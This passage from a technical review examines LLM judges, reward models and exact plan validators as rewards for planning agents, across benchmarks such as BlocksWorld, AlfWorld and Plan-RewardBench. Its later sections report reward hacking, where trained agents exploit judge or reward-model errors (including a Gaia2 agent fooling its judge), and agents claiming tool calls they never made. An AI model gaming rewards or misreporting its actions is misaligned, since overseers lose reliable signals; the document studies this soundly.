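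### Early tests

*Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) tested open-weight models as judges of single moves in KeyRoom, a small level of the game MiniHack where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. Each model received the map before and after a move, drawn in text symbols, and had to report whether the move achieved a subgoal. A person labelled the same 256 moves and found that 171 picked up the key or unlocked the door.

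The prompt listed these two subgoals in one version, while the model had to work out its own in the other. The scores are F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the model reports.

| Model, reading the full game screen | Subgoals given | Model's own subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.73 | 0.77 |
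| Llama-3-70B | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Command-R | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always answering "yes" (calculated) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row makes it hard to accept Pignatelli and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models are effective judges. Two-thirds of the moves achieve a subgoal, so a judge that always answered "yes" would beat nearly every model. Llama-3-70B does better when it uses its own subgoals, mostly because it answers "yes" more often. It wrongly credits 66 of the 85 unproductive moves, up from 3. Some of those moves may achieve reasonable subgoals that the person didn't list, such as finding the stairs. The researchers didn't train an agent with these judgements, so the experiment is only weak evidence for zero-shot rewards.

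The best-known negative result is about whole solutions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 check solutions to four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Invalid solutions accepted | Valid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24) | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring (giving connected points different colours) | 6.5% | 95.8% |
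| BlocksWorld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery BlocksWorld (the same puzzle with its terms disguised) | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 rejected almost every proposed solution in graph colouring and Mystery BlocksWorld, so its low rate of accepting wrong ones is weak evidence that it can judge them. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 71.8% for BlocksWorld, but its error counts imply 82.4%.

The researchers then let GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers for up to 15 rounds. The share of correct answers rose from 40% to 55% in BlocksWorld but fell in the other three, for example from 16% to 2% in graph colouring. The share in BlocksWorld reached 87% when the plan validator VAL replaced GPT-4 as the critic and reported the first error each time.

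### What newer models achieve

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* that the prompt was a large part of the problem. They had the model go through a plan one action at a time, looking up each action's preconditions, checking whether they held, and writing down the resulting state. On BlocksWorld problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, or 89.3% with voting across five critiques of each plan. With VAL as the critic, the rate was 91.5%, so the judge's mistakes lowered the voting result by only about two points.

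The instructions matter a great deal. On problems with up to seven blocks, the researchers removed parts of the critique prompt one after another:

| Critique prompt | Success before critique | Success after up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no worked examples | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of the domain | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three steps | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

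Simply asking for a check of the plan was almost useless, but a better prompt isn't enough for every model. Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 check BlocksWorld plans step by step. It accepted fewer invalid plans (7.6%) but rejected more valid ones (23.9%), and the full loop solved 53% of the problems, no better than before. Bohnet and colleagues found no gain in BlocksWorld with the smaller Gemma 2 27B.

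On *ACPBench* (2024), which tests seven planning skills including plan validation, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 did clearly better than the best non-reasoning models on multiple-choice questions but no better on yes/no questions.

The most recent measurements are better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used a harder version of that benchmark with open-ended questions from 13 PDDL domains. A symbolic program grades the answers. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, when it reasons before answering:

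| Question type | Correct |
|---|---|
| Validating a plan | 93.1% |
| Working out the state after an action | 76.2% |
| Reasoning about which conditions can be reached | 56.9% |
| Finding landmarks, which every solution must pass through | 53.8% |
| Identifying the actions that are possible now | 39.2% |
| Reasoning about which actions can ever become possible | 6.9% |

Validation is the easiest of these tasks for the model, probably because the plan already supplies the actions to check. To give a step-wise reward, the judge also has to work out whether the goal is still reachable from the agent's current position and what remains to be done. This is closer to the reachability and landmark questions, where larger models and longer reasoning helped much less.

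Validation accuracy averaged only 45.5% across all models and settings, but some of those models had under a billion parameters. Huang and colleagues didn't test the leading proprietary models, so the best judges now available probably do better than Qwen3.5-27B.

They also found that a model's written verdict can be less accurate than a prediction made from its internal activations. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a candidate answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' own verdicts were right 50% of the time. The probe needs labelled examples, so it is in effect a tiny learned reward model. Nobody has tested whether such probes transfer to new domains better than the reward models in RewardPrediction.

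### Plan-RewardBench

Formal plans are either valid or not, but much of what agents do is harder to grade. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests judges on agents that call software tools for a user. (This is a different group from the one behind ScienceWorld.) The judge must choose the better run in each of 1,171 pairs.

| Task family | Pairs | What the preferred run does | Common faults in the distractor |
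|---|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | completes every part with suitable tools | repeats calls or leaves a part unfinished |
| Robust error recovery | 361 | works out why a call failed and changes it | repeats the failed call unchanged |
| Tool irrelevance or unavailability | 275 | answers directly, or admits that no tool can help | claims to have used a tool it never called |
| Safety refusal | 51 | refuses a harmful request promptly | helps with the request |

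The tasks come from Toucan, a collection of agent runs with real tools and recorded outputs. Wang and colleagues had several models attempt each task again, and these unaltered attempts make up 70% of the runs. Another 22% are good runs that a language model altered slightly, for example by making the agent rely on an outdated constraint, while keeping the tool calls and outputs the same. The remaining 8% contain errors inserted by rule, such as a dropped budget limit.

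A panel of language models then scored every run from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each family. In each pair, the preferred run has a high score and the distractor has a lower one, often by a single point. The researchers matched runs by features such as length so that a judge couldn't succeed by always choosing the longer answer. They discarded cases that were still ambiguous after a second review and kept only pairs where a direct comparison confirmed the order.

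They tested 12 prompted judges and nine trained reward models. Six of the trained models are scalar, which means that they give each run a number. The other three are generative and write a critique before choosing. Guessing would give 50%. The planning column here is the mean of four published scores, for easy and hard tasks with one or several user requests, and each of the four counts separately in the overall score:

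| Evaluator | Type | Planning | Recovery | Tool irrelevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | judge | 74.1 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | judge | 71.3 | 66.8 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | judge | 73.1 | 68.8 | 59.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 72.3 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | judge | 65.6 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 69.1 |
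| DeepSeek-R1 | judge | 70.7 | 68.0 | 59.1 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-Max | judge | 70.7 | 68.6 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | judge | 66.9 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5 | judge | 64.0 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | judge | 71.4 | 68.7 | 60.3 | 57.4 | 67.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.9 | 54.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | judge | 73.5 | 74.9 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 66.8 |
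| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | scalar | 66.9 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 56.9 | 66.5 |
| RRM-32B | generative | 69.1 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | scalar | 69.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 53.9 | 65.9 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | generative | 66.2 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| RM-R1-32B | generative | 66.7 | 62.2 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | scalar | 65.8 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
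| Kimi-K2-Thinking | judge | 59.4 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 78.6 | 61.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 52.1 | 49.3 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | judge | 50.8 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 |

The top nine are within 1.5 points of each other, and there are too few pairs to tell which is best. The comparison also doesn't show whether reward training helps, because the reward models in it are general-purpose. They are zero-shot here too, and none had the kind of agent training that AgentRM had.

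Reasoning didn't help models judge plans here. Qwen3-235B scores 73.1 in its ordinary version and 66.9 in its reasoning version, and GPT-5 scores only 64.0. On the hardest tasks, which involve several user requests, GPT-5 gets 45.8%, although that figure is based on just 73 pairs. Careful reasoning is an obvious advantage when a plan breaks a rule. It may matter less when two plans differ by a redundant tool call, because the judge then has to penalize the extra call as much as the rubric does.

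The labels are also somewhat doubtful because language models produced them. Wang and colleagues had people compare 291 of the pairs and report good agreement between two people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but this doesn't measure how often people agreed with the labels. A judge's score of 70% may therefore understate or overstate how well it matches human preferences.

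A test on a separate tool-calling benchmark suggests that some evaluators' scores can help select better runs. The researchers sampled four runs per task from an agent and used different evaluators to choose one. Random choice scored 49.3, Qwen-Plus 55.1 and a perfect selector 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice. The scalar Skywork model scored 52.1, and Llama-3.2-8B was no better than chance.

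### Does accuracy fall as runs get longer?

Wang and colleagues report that evaluators' accuracy is fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but drops sharply above 32,000, where several do worse than guessing. Accuracy drops most steeply for prompted judges, probably because they read both runs at once, while a scalar model reads each run separately.

The evidence for the sharp drop is thin, though. The longest single run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, so only two very long runs together can exceed 32,000. Few pairs can be that long, since even in the family of tasks with the longest runs, two average runs come to about 13,000 tokens. Accuracy by number of turns also looks quite different:

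| Turns in the run | Prompted judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The judges do better on the runs with the most turns than on those with the fewest. The shortest runs are mostly from the tool-irrelevance family, which is difficult for other reasons, so neither result separates the effect of length from that of task type. A cleaner test would add harmless steps to the same pairs and measure how often the verdict changes.

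### Recurring faults

Judges' scores are often coarse. Pignatelli and colleagues' judges can only answer yes or no, so a reward based on their answers would be the same for walking towards a key as for walking away from it. A finer scale doesn't solve this if many runs still get the same score.

Language models also give inconsistent verdicts on the same plan. When Bohnet and colleagues used the majority verdict of five critiques instead of a single critique, success on the larger BlocksWorld problems rose from 79.7% to 84.6%. Voting would not have helped if the model had reached the same verdict every time.

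Judges can accept an agent's false account of what it did. In Plan-RewardBench's tool-irrelevance family, the most common fault is claiming to have used a tool that the agent never called. 15 of the 21 evaluators score below 65% in this family, even though such a claim should be easy to check against the log. Part of the reason may be what Wang and colleagues call effort bias, a preference for agents that make unnecessary tool calls over those that simply answer.

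An agent's own report deserves little trust. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents on 50 planning tasks, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The agents recognised an impossible task in under 10% of attempts. Adding a language model as a critic gave no improvement over an agent that only alternated between reasoning and acting. The study used four models, including the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do better.

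Feedback from a strong model can help somewhat. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro graded draft plans from three other models and explained their faults, and those models then revised their plans. Scores rose by 3.4 to 5.5 points on one tool-use benchmark and by 0.03 to 0.07 on another. But the revised plans were compared only with the unrevised ones, so some of the gain could come from having a second try.

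Missed preconditions are a particular problem for planning. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 BlocksWorld plans containing an impossible action, and it accepted 30 of them. It named the right action and the unmet precondition in only 8. It rejected 98 of 100 plans that were possible but didn't reach the goal, but it identified that problem in only 12. A judge can therefore classify plans accurately while giving feedback that would mislead an agent.

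Finally, a judge can't use evidence that is missing from its prompt, though leaving information out can also help. When Pignatelli and colleagues showed only the area around the agent, F1 rose for most models, presumably because there was less clutter. But Llama-3-8B's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.45 when it had to find its own subgoals. Long histories are also a problem for Bohnet and colleagues' method, which keeps earlier plans and critiques in the prompt. If the prompt gets too long, the program stops and returns the latest plan, even though the judge has rejected it.

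### The cost of a judgement

None of these studies gives a price per scored step, but the published lengths allow an estimate. An average run in the hardest planning group of Plan-RewardBench has about 21 turns and 6,500 tokens, of which 1,400 describe the tools. Judging only the finished run means reading those 6,500 tokens once. A judge that scores every turn has to read the tool descriptions 21 times and the growing history each time:

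$$21 \times 1{,}400 + 5{,}100 \times \frac{21 + 1}{2} \approx 86{,}000$$

That is about 4,100 input tokens per scored step, and the total is 13 times that of one final judgement. Caching the text already processed would reduce the computation considerably.

More careful checking takes more computation. For the Game of 24, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's verification accuracy from 87.0% to 98.8%, but it needed 17 times as many output tokens, which more than doubled the cost. In Bohnet and colleagues' BlocksWorld tests, the whole process took about six model calls per problem with single critiques and 14 with five votes.

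### When an exact checker is enough

A plan validator such as VAL avoids these faults because it follows the rules of the domain mechanically:

1. It starts from the list of facts that are true at the beginning.
2. It checks that every precondition of the first action is on the list. If one is missing, the plan is invalid, and the validator can report which one.
3. It adds and removes facts according to the action's effects, then moves on to the next action.
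4. After the last action, it checks whether the goal conditions hold.

If the red block is on the orange block, the orange block is on the blue block, and the plan begins by lifting the orange block, the validator rejects the plan at step 2 because the orange block has another block on top. The validator needs no training data and gives the same answer every time.

A plan checker such as VAL makes both learned rewards and judges unnecessary for choosing among complete plans. Stechly and colleagues sampled up to 15 plans per BlocksWorld problem from GPT-4 with the same prompt and stopped when VAL accepted one. This solved 68% of the problems without any critique, compared with 55% when GPT-4 judged its own plans. Belcamino and colleagues used VAL's result as a training reward, so they needed no reward model. An environment's own success test can replace the checker if the agent can safely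 try a task several times, as in a simulator but not in a real shop.

A validator only checks whether a plan works, so to score unfinished plans, a developer also needs a planner to find the shortest way to the goal from the current state. In a small BlocksWorld problem, the planner can find the exact number of moves left, which gives an exact step-wise reward. In a large problem, finding the shortest solution may take too long, so an estimate is useful.

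All of this requires a correct formal description and the current state. An AlfWorld agent isn't told where the potato is, even though the simulator stores its location. WebShop has no PDDL rule for whether a shopper will like a pair of sandals. Language models can't yet reliably write the missing description. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which PDDL written by language models was usually valid in form but had the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

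Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had Qwen3.5-27B write a Python program to answer each planning question. Accuracy on plan validation fell from 93.1% to 55.4%. Across all question types, the programs explored the possible states correctly for 325 of 1,040 questions, and all 325 answers were right. Most failures came from programs that described the problem wrongly or searched it incorrectly. So a developer who has a language model write the checker still has to test it, for example on plans known to succeed or fail.

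## Do more accurate rewards lead to better plans?

Shen and colleagues compared agents with and without StateFactory in three domains, and the agent guided by StateFactory completed more tasks in each. The comparison changed several things besides the reward, so it doesn't show that an accurate reward caused the gain. Other experiments suggest that better evaluators usually help agents choose, but that an evaluator's average error doesn't reliably predict how much it helps.

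The baseline is ReAct, an agent that writes a short thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats:

| Domain | ReAct | ReAct with StateFactory | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 34.33% | 55.97% | 21.64 |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00% | 93.00% | 8.00 |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63% | 35.03% | 12.40 |

Shen and colleagues don't report how many tasks they used. The AlfWorld rates match 46 and 75 successes out of 134, the size of AlfWorld's unseen test set. A difference of 29 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance. If BlocksWorld had 100 tasks, the gain there is eight tasks, which could be due to chance.

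The StateFactory paper also doesn't name the language model that drives the agent, and its AlfWorld baseline is low. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) ran ReAct on the same kind of tasks with several models from 2024. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 29.9% of tasks, GPT-4o in 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 76.1%. The prompts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but switching to a better model without any reward can apparently raise the success rate more than StateFactory did. Nobody has tested whether StateFactory still helps an agent that already succeeds in 76% of tasks.

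### How the reward reaches the agent

Each of the three shortlisted commands, or five in ScienceWorld, gets this reward:

$$\text{reward} = \hat{r}_{\text{after}} - \hat{r}_{\text{now}} - \lambda p$$

$\hat{r}_{\text{now}}$ is StateFactory's score for the current state, and $\hat{r}_{\text{after}}$ is its score for the state the command is expected to lead to. The penalty $p$ is 1 if the command repeats something and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Shen and colleagues don't give the value of $\lambda$ or define what counts as a repetition. Subtracting the current score doesn't change the order of the candidates, because that score is the same for all of them. The subtraction only lets the agent see whether a command is expected to bring any progress.

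The invented similarity values from the potato run show how this might work. When the agent has just found the potato, the similarity is 0.35. Taking the potato would lower it to 0.25, a reward of −0.10, while walking to the microwave empty-handed would earn 0, so the agent has to ignore the reward to correctly take the potato. Two steps later, heating the potato earns a very helpful reward of 0.40. The agent can override a bad reward because the rewards are only added to its prompt.

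It isn't clear how the system predicts the next state. StateFactory normally reads an observation, but there is none before the agent acts. The only explanation, in the appendix, is that StateFactory "projects" the outcome without computationally intensive simulation, which suggests that its language model predicts what would happen. This is easy for "heat potato 1" but not for "open drawer 6", because the drawer's contents are unknown until it is opened. If the researchers instead tried each command in a copy of the environment, the agent would see inside three containers in the step it takes to open one, and much of the gain in AlfWorld could come from that.

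### What else could explain the gain

The prompt used to generate the shortlist also includes advice that the baseline doesn't get. In AlfWorld, the advice is to avoid loops and containers that turned out to be empty, to take the target object when the model sees it, and to explore new areas when stuck. In ScienceWorld, the prompt includes a warning that focusing on the wrong object loses 100 points. In BlocksWorld, the advice is to free blocked blocks first. An agent with this shortlist but no scores might already do much better than plain ReAct.

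Shen and colleagues say that the rewards help the agent break out of "deadlocks" in its reasoning. A repetition penalty would do this even if the rest of the reward were random.

The BlocksWorld result makes these alternatives more plausible. StateFactory's error there is 0.427, its highest in any domain, and a reward based on resemblance to the goal can hardly guide an agent through the moves that take a stack apart. The success rate still rose from 85% to 93%, and the advice about blocked blocks covers exactly those moves.

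The test also doesn't include an agent guided by an LLM judge or a learned reward model. The judge has a lower error than StateFactory in BlocksWorld (0.363) and a higher error in AlfWorld and ScienceWorld. If more accurate rewards lead to better plans, a judge in the same set-up should help more than StateFactory in BlocksWorld and less in the other two.

The closest result for a learned reward model comes from Choudhury, who trained one on AlfWorld itself. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, samples 16 responses at every turn and carries out the one that the reward model scores highest:

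| Agent | Alone | Choosing among 16 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After two rounds | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After three rounds | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Here the agent alone and the agent with the reward model differ only in selection, so these gains of 3 to 10 points come from the reward model. But that model was trained extensively in the domain, so the gains aren't evidence about zero-shot rewards.

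### One tree search

Shen and colleagues also combine StateFactory with Monte Carlo tree search, and they say in their abstract that this improves planning. Their evidence is a single AlfWorld run, the CD and desk lamp task already described, which the agent finishes in 13 steps. They don't report a success rate or compare the result with search without StateFactory.

The example prompt for the model that simulates the environment lists the hidden state of the room, including a credit card in a closed drawer. If the search used prompts like this one, its simulations could reveal where objects are before the agent has found them, which would remove much of the difficulty of AlfWorld.

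### How a lower error can lead to a worse choice

A predictor can have a low EPIC distance over a whole run and still get the one comparison that matters to the planner wrong.

Suppose the agent is at the microwave with a cold potato and can either heat it or carry it to the table. Heating it leaves two steps to go. Carrying it over cold leaves four, because the agent has to come back. Two invented predictors score the relevant states:

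| State | True progress | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potato found | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Potato in hand | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| At the microwave, potato cold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Potato heated** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| At the table, potato hot | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Hot potato on the table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **At the table, potato cold** | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

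Over all seven states, A has an EPIC distance of 0.27 and B has 0.32. But A leads the agent to take a cold potato to the table, because 0.75 is more than 0.67, while B correctly leads it to heat the potato. On the expert's run alone, which leaves out the last row, A has a perfect distance of 0 and B has 0.33.

A scorer's usefulness also depends on which model produces the candidates. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied a model that had to solve school maths problems and put each answer in a required format. Further training raised the model's success rate on single attempts from 30.2% to 64.7%. But when a scorer picked one of 16 attempts, the same training lowered the success rate from 73.4% to 67.3%, even though the 16 attempts included a good answer more often after training.

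Before the training, most failed attempts had the wrong format, and the scorer was very good at rejecting those. Afterwards, 96% of the failures had the right format but a wrong answer, and the scorer could hardly distinguish these from successes. The random runs in RewardPrediction are similarly easy to reject, whereas a competent agent's three candidate commands are all likely to look purposeful.

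### How accurate does an evaluator have to be?

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024; not the group behind VLWM-critic or ARMAP) measured how accurate an evaluator needs to be for different planning methods. It compared tree search with re-ranking (another name for Best-of-N) on database queries and short maths programs written by a 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers built an artificial evaluator that returned each program's true score but inverted it at random some of the time.

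Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, then improved sharply at 90%. The researchers concluded that tree search needs an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy to be worth using.

Their tests with real evaluators suggest that even 90% may not be enough. These are the results on 400 database questions, where the model's single most likely answer was right 62.3% of the time:

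| Evaluator | Correct program preferred to a wrong one | Success with re-ranking | Success with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5, shown what the program returns | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, shown the same | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect evaluator | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Re-ranking with plain GPT-3.5 as the evaluator lowers success by 4 points compared with using no evaluator. Even with a simulated evaluator that is 90% accurate, tree search doesn't beat re-ranking, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long. The simulation may have been too favorable because its mistakes were random. A real evaluator tends to make the same mistake about similar programs, so looking at more of them doesn't help. Chen and colleagues examined 28 questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong, and attributed 17 of the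 failures to the evaluator. The search had often committed to a partial program that the evaluator had scored too highly, and hardly explored anything else.

The models are old and the tasks involve no environment to explore, so the 90% figure may not hold for agents. But AgentRM fits the pattern. It was about 72% accurate on held-out tasks, and it helped slightly more in Best-of-5 than in step-level beam search.

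Newer work on mathematics finds the same weakness when search widens. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), search guided by a learned evaluator starts ahead of repeated sampling but falls behind as the number of samples grows. At 32 samples, it trails by more on problems unlike the training data, which are the kind any reward model faces in a new domain. *Thomson* (2026) reports that on open-ended writing tasks, the best candidate in a pool keeps improving with more computation, but reward models' scores correlate too weakly with quality to identify it.

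Better checking does improve accuracy in some settings. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits a research question into smaller questions and checks each sampled answer against all of them. With four search attempts per question, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by an average of 8.2 points across four benchmarks.

### Searching for mistakes

An agent that picks the candidate with the highest score tends to pick the largest overestimate. If several candidates are equally good and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen candidate's score is too high by about 0.08 with three candidates, 0.12 with five and 0.25 with a hundred. This does no harm if the candidates really are equally good, but the agent can choose badly if a rare bad state gets a very high score.

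A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose a test set has 1,000 states with true progress spread evenly from 0 to 1. An estimator is exactly right on 999 of them but gives 1.1 to a state whose true progress is 0. Its EPIC distance is about 0.06, far better than anything in RewardPrediction. Yet an agent that maximises this score and can reach that state will always go there and fail. The upper bound on regret that Gleave and colleagues proved accounts for this through its factor $K$, which would be about 1,000 here and make the bound useless.

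Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that some change in behaviour will raise the estimated reward and lower the true one, unless the two rank all possible ways of behaving identically or one of the rewards ranks every behaviour equally. In principle, then, every practical estimator can be exploited, but this matters only if the agent finds the exploit. In Skalse and colleagues' own experiments, EPIC distance tracked worst-case regret much less closely than the STARC measures did.

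Choosing among a few candidates makes this unlikely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a limit on how far Best-of-N can move an agent from its usual behaviour, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{divergence} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The limit is 0.43 for three candidates, 0.81 for five and 3.9 for 128. If one run in a hundred exploits the reward model, a set of five runs will include such a run about 5% of the time, and a set of 128 about 72%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same two phases, in which best-of-N works while N is small and then starts to select unusual outputs that the reward model overrates.

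However, divergence accumulates when an agent chooses by score at every step. An agent that always took the best-scoring of three sampled commands for 20 steps could reach a KL divergence of up to 8.6 nats from its original policy, as much as from choosing the best of roughly 15,000 complete runs. The scores influence the agent in the StateFactory test less strongly because it can ignore them.

### Training an agent against the reward

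Training exploits a reward model's errors much more than selection does, because the agent can learn to produce the outputs that the model overrates. Choudhury measured this in AlfWorld by training a reward model on 10,000 of the agent's own runs to predict the final result, then training the agent to maximise the model's scores. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree when the agent started exploiting one of them, but all of their scores kept rising too.

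This happened in the domain that the reward model was trained on. We expect a reward model to make more mistakes that an agent can exploit in an unfamiliar domain, but nobody has tested this with the models in RewardPrediction, or trained an agent against StateFactory.

LLM judges have the same problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

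$$\text{score} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Averaging several of the judge's scores reduces the noise but not the bias, and training can exploit that bias to raise the score without improving the plans. StateFactory has no judge, but it has its own biases. Its formula allows one bar of soap to count as two. If that happens in a task that requires two bars, training would teach the agent to stop after putting the first one in the cabinet.

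A stronger judge remains more reliable during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions under two judges and used a panel of stronger models to check the results. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, quality peaked at step 200 and then declined. About 39% of the newly credited points were undeserved at first, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. With the larger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the undeserved share stayed between 15% and 21%, and quality was still improving when training ended.

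*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task with an exact checker, which lets it separate the effect of a flawed reward from that of the training method. Training on the exact reward raised true performance from 0.731 to 0.871. The same training with one flawed verifier lowered true performance to 0.667, although the verifier's score was 0.940.

Agents that use tools can also learn to fool a judge. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training found outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, and the researchers had to add another check to stop it. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) tested whether agents would learn to raise their score by making fewer claims, but none did in 180 runs, even under more than a hundred times the search pressure of normal use. The paper attributes this largely to how the system was built, so the result may not carry over to other agents.

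A reward model that is good at picking the best of several attempts can still fail as a training reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for programming agents that were almost equally good at this selection task, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used for training, the first produced steady improvement and the second made training collapse. The second was worse at separating successes from failures across all attempts, and its scores were a poorer guide to the probability of success. These weaknesses matter more in training, where every score affects what the agent learns, than in selection, which depends only on the top of the ranking.

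Even a reward that ranks outputs perfectly can be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shrank the differences between the true reward's scores without changing their order. A language model trained on this reward did worse than models trained on less accurate rewards with larger differences. EPIC distance ignores scale, so it wouldn't detect the change if every difference shrank by the same factor.

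The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to keep retraining the reward model on the agent's latest runs. Choudhury did this between rounds, and the success rate rose from 73.9% to 85.8% and then to 88.1% before levelling off. According to *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), each round reduces over-optimisation, but by less than the one before. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, still lists the robustness of judges under sustained training as an open problem.

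Retraining can also make a reward model worse. As an agent improves, its latest runs contain fewer of the basic failures that the reward model needs to recognise, and a model retrained only on those runs may lose the ability to detect them. Cieślak and Łubiński found this in a task on heart recordings, where retrained scorers became worse at catching violations that the current agent no longer produced. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this decline.
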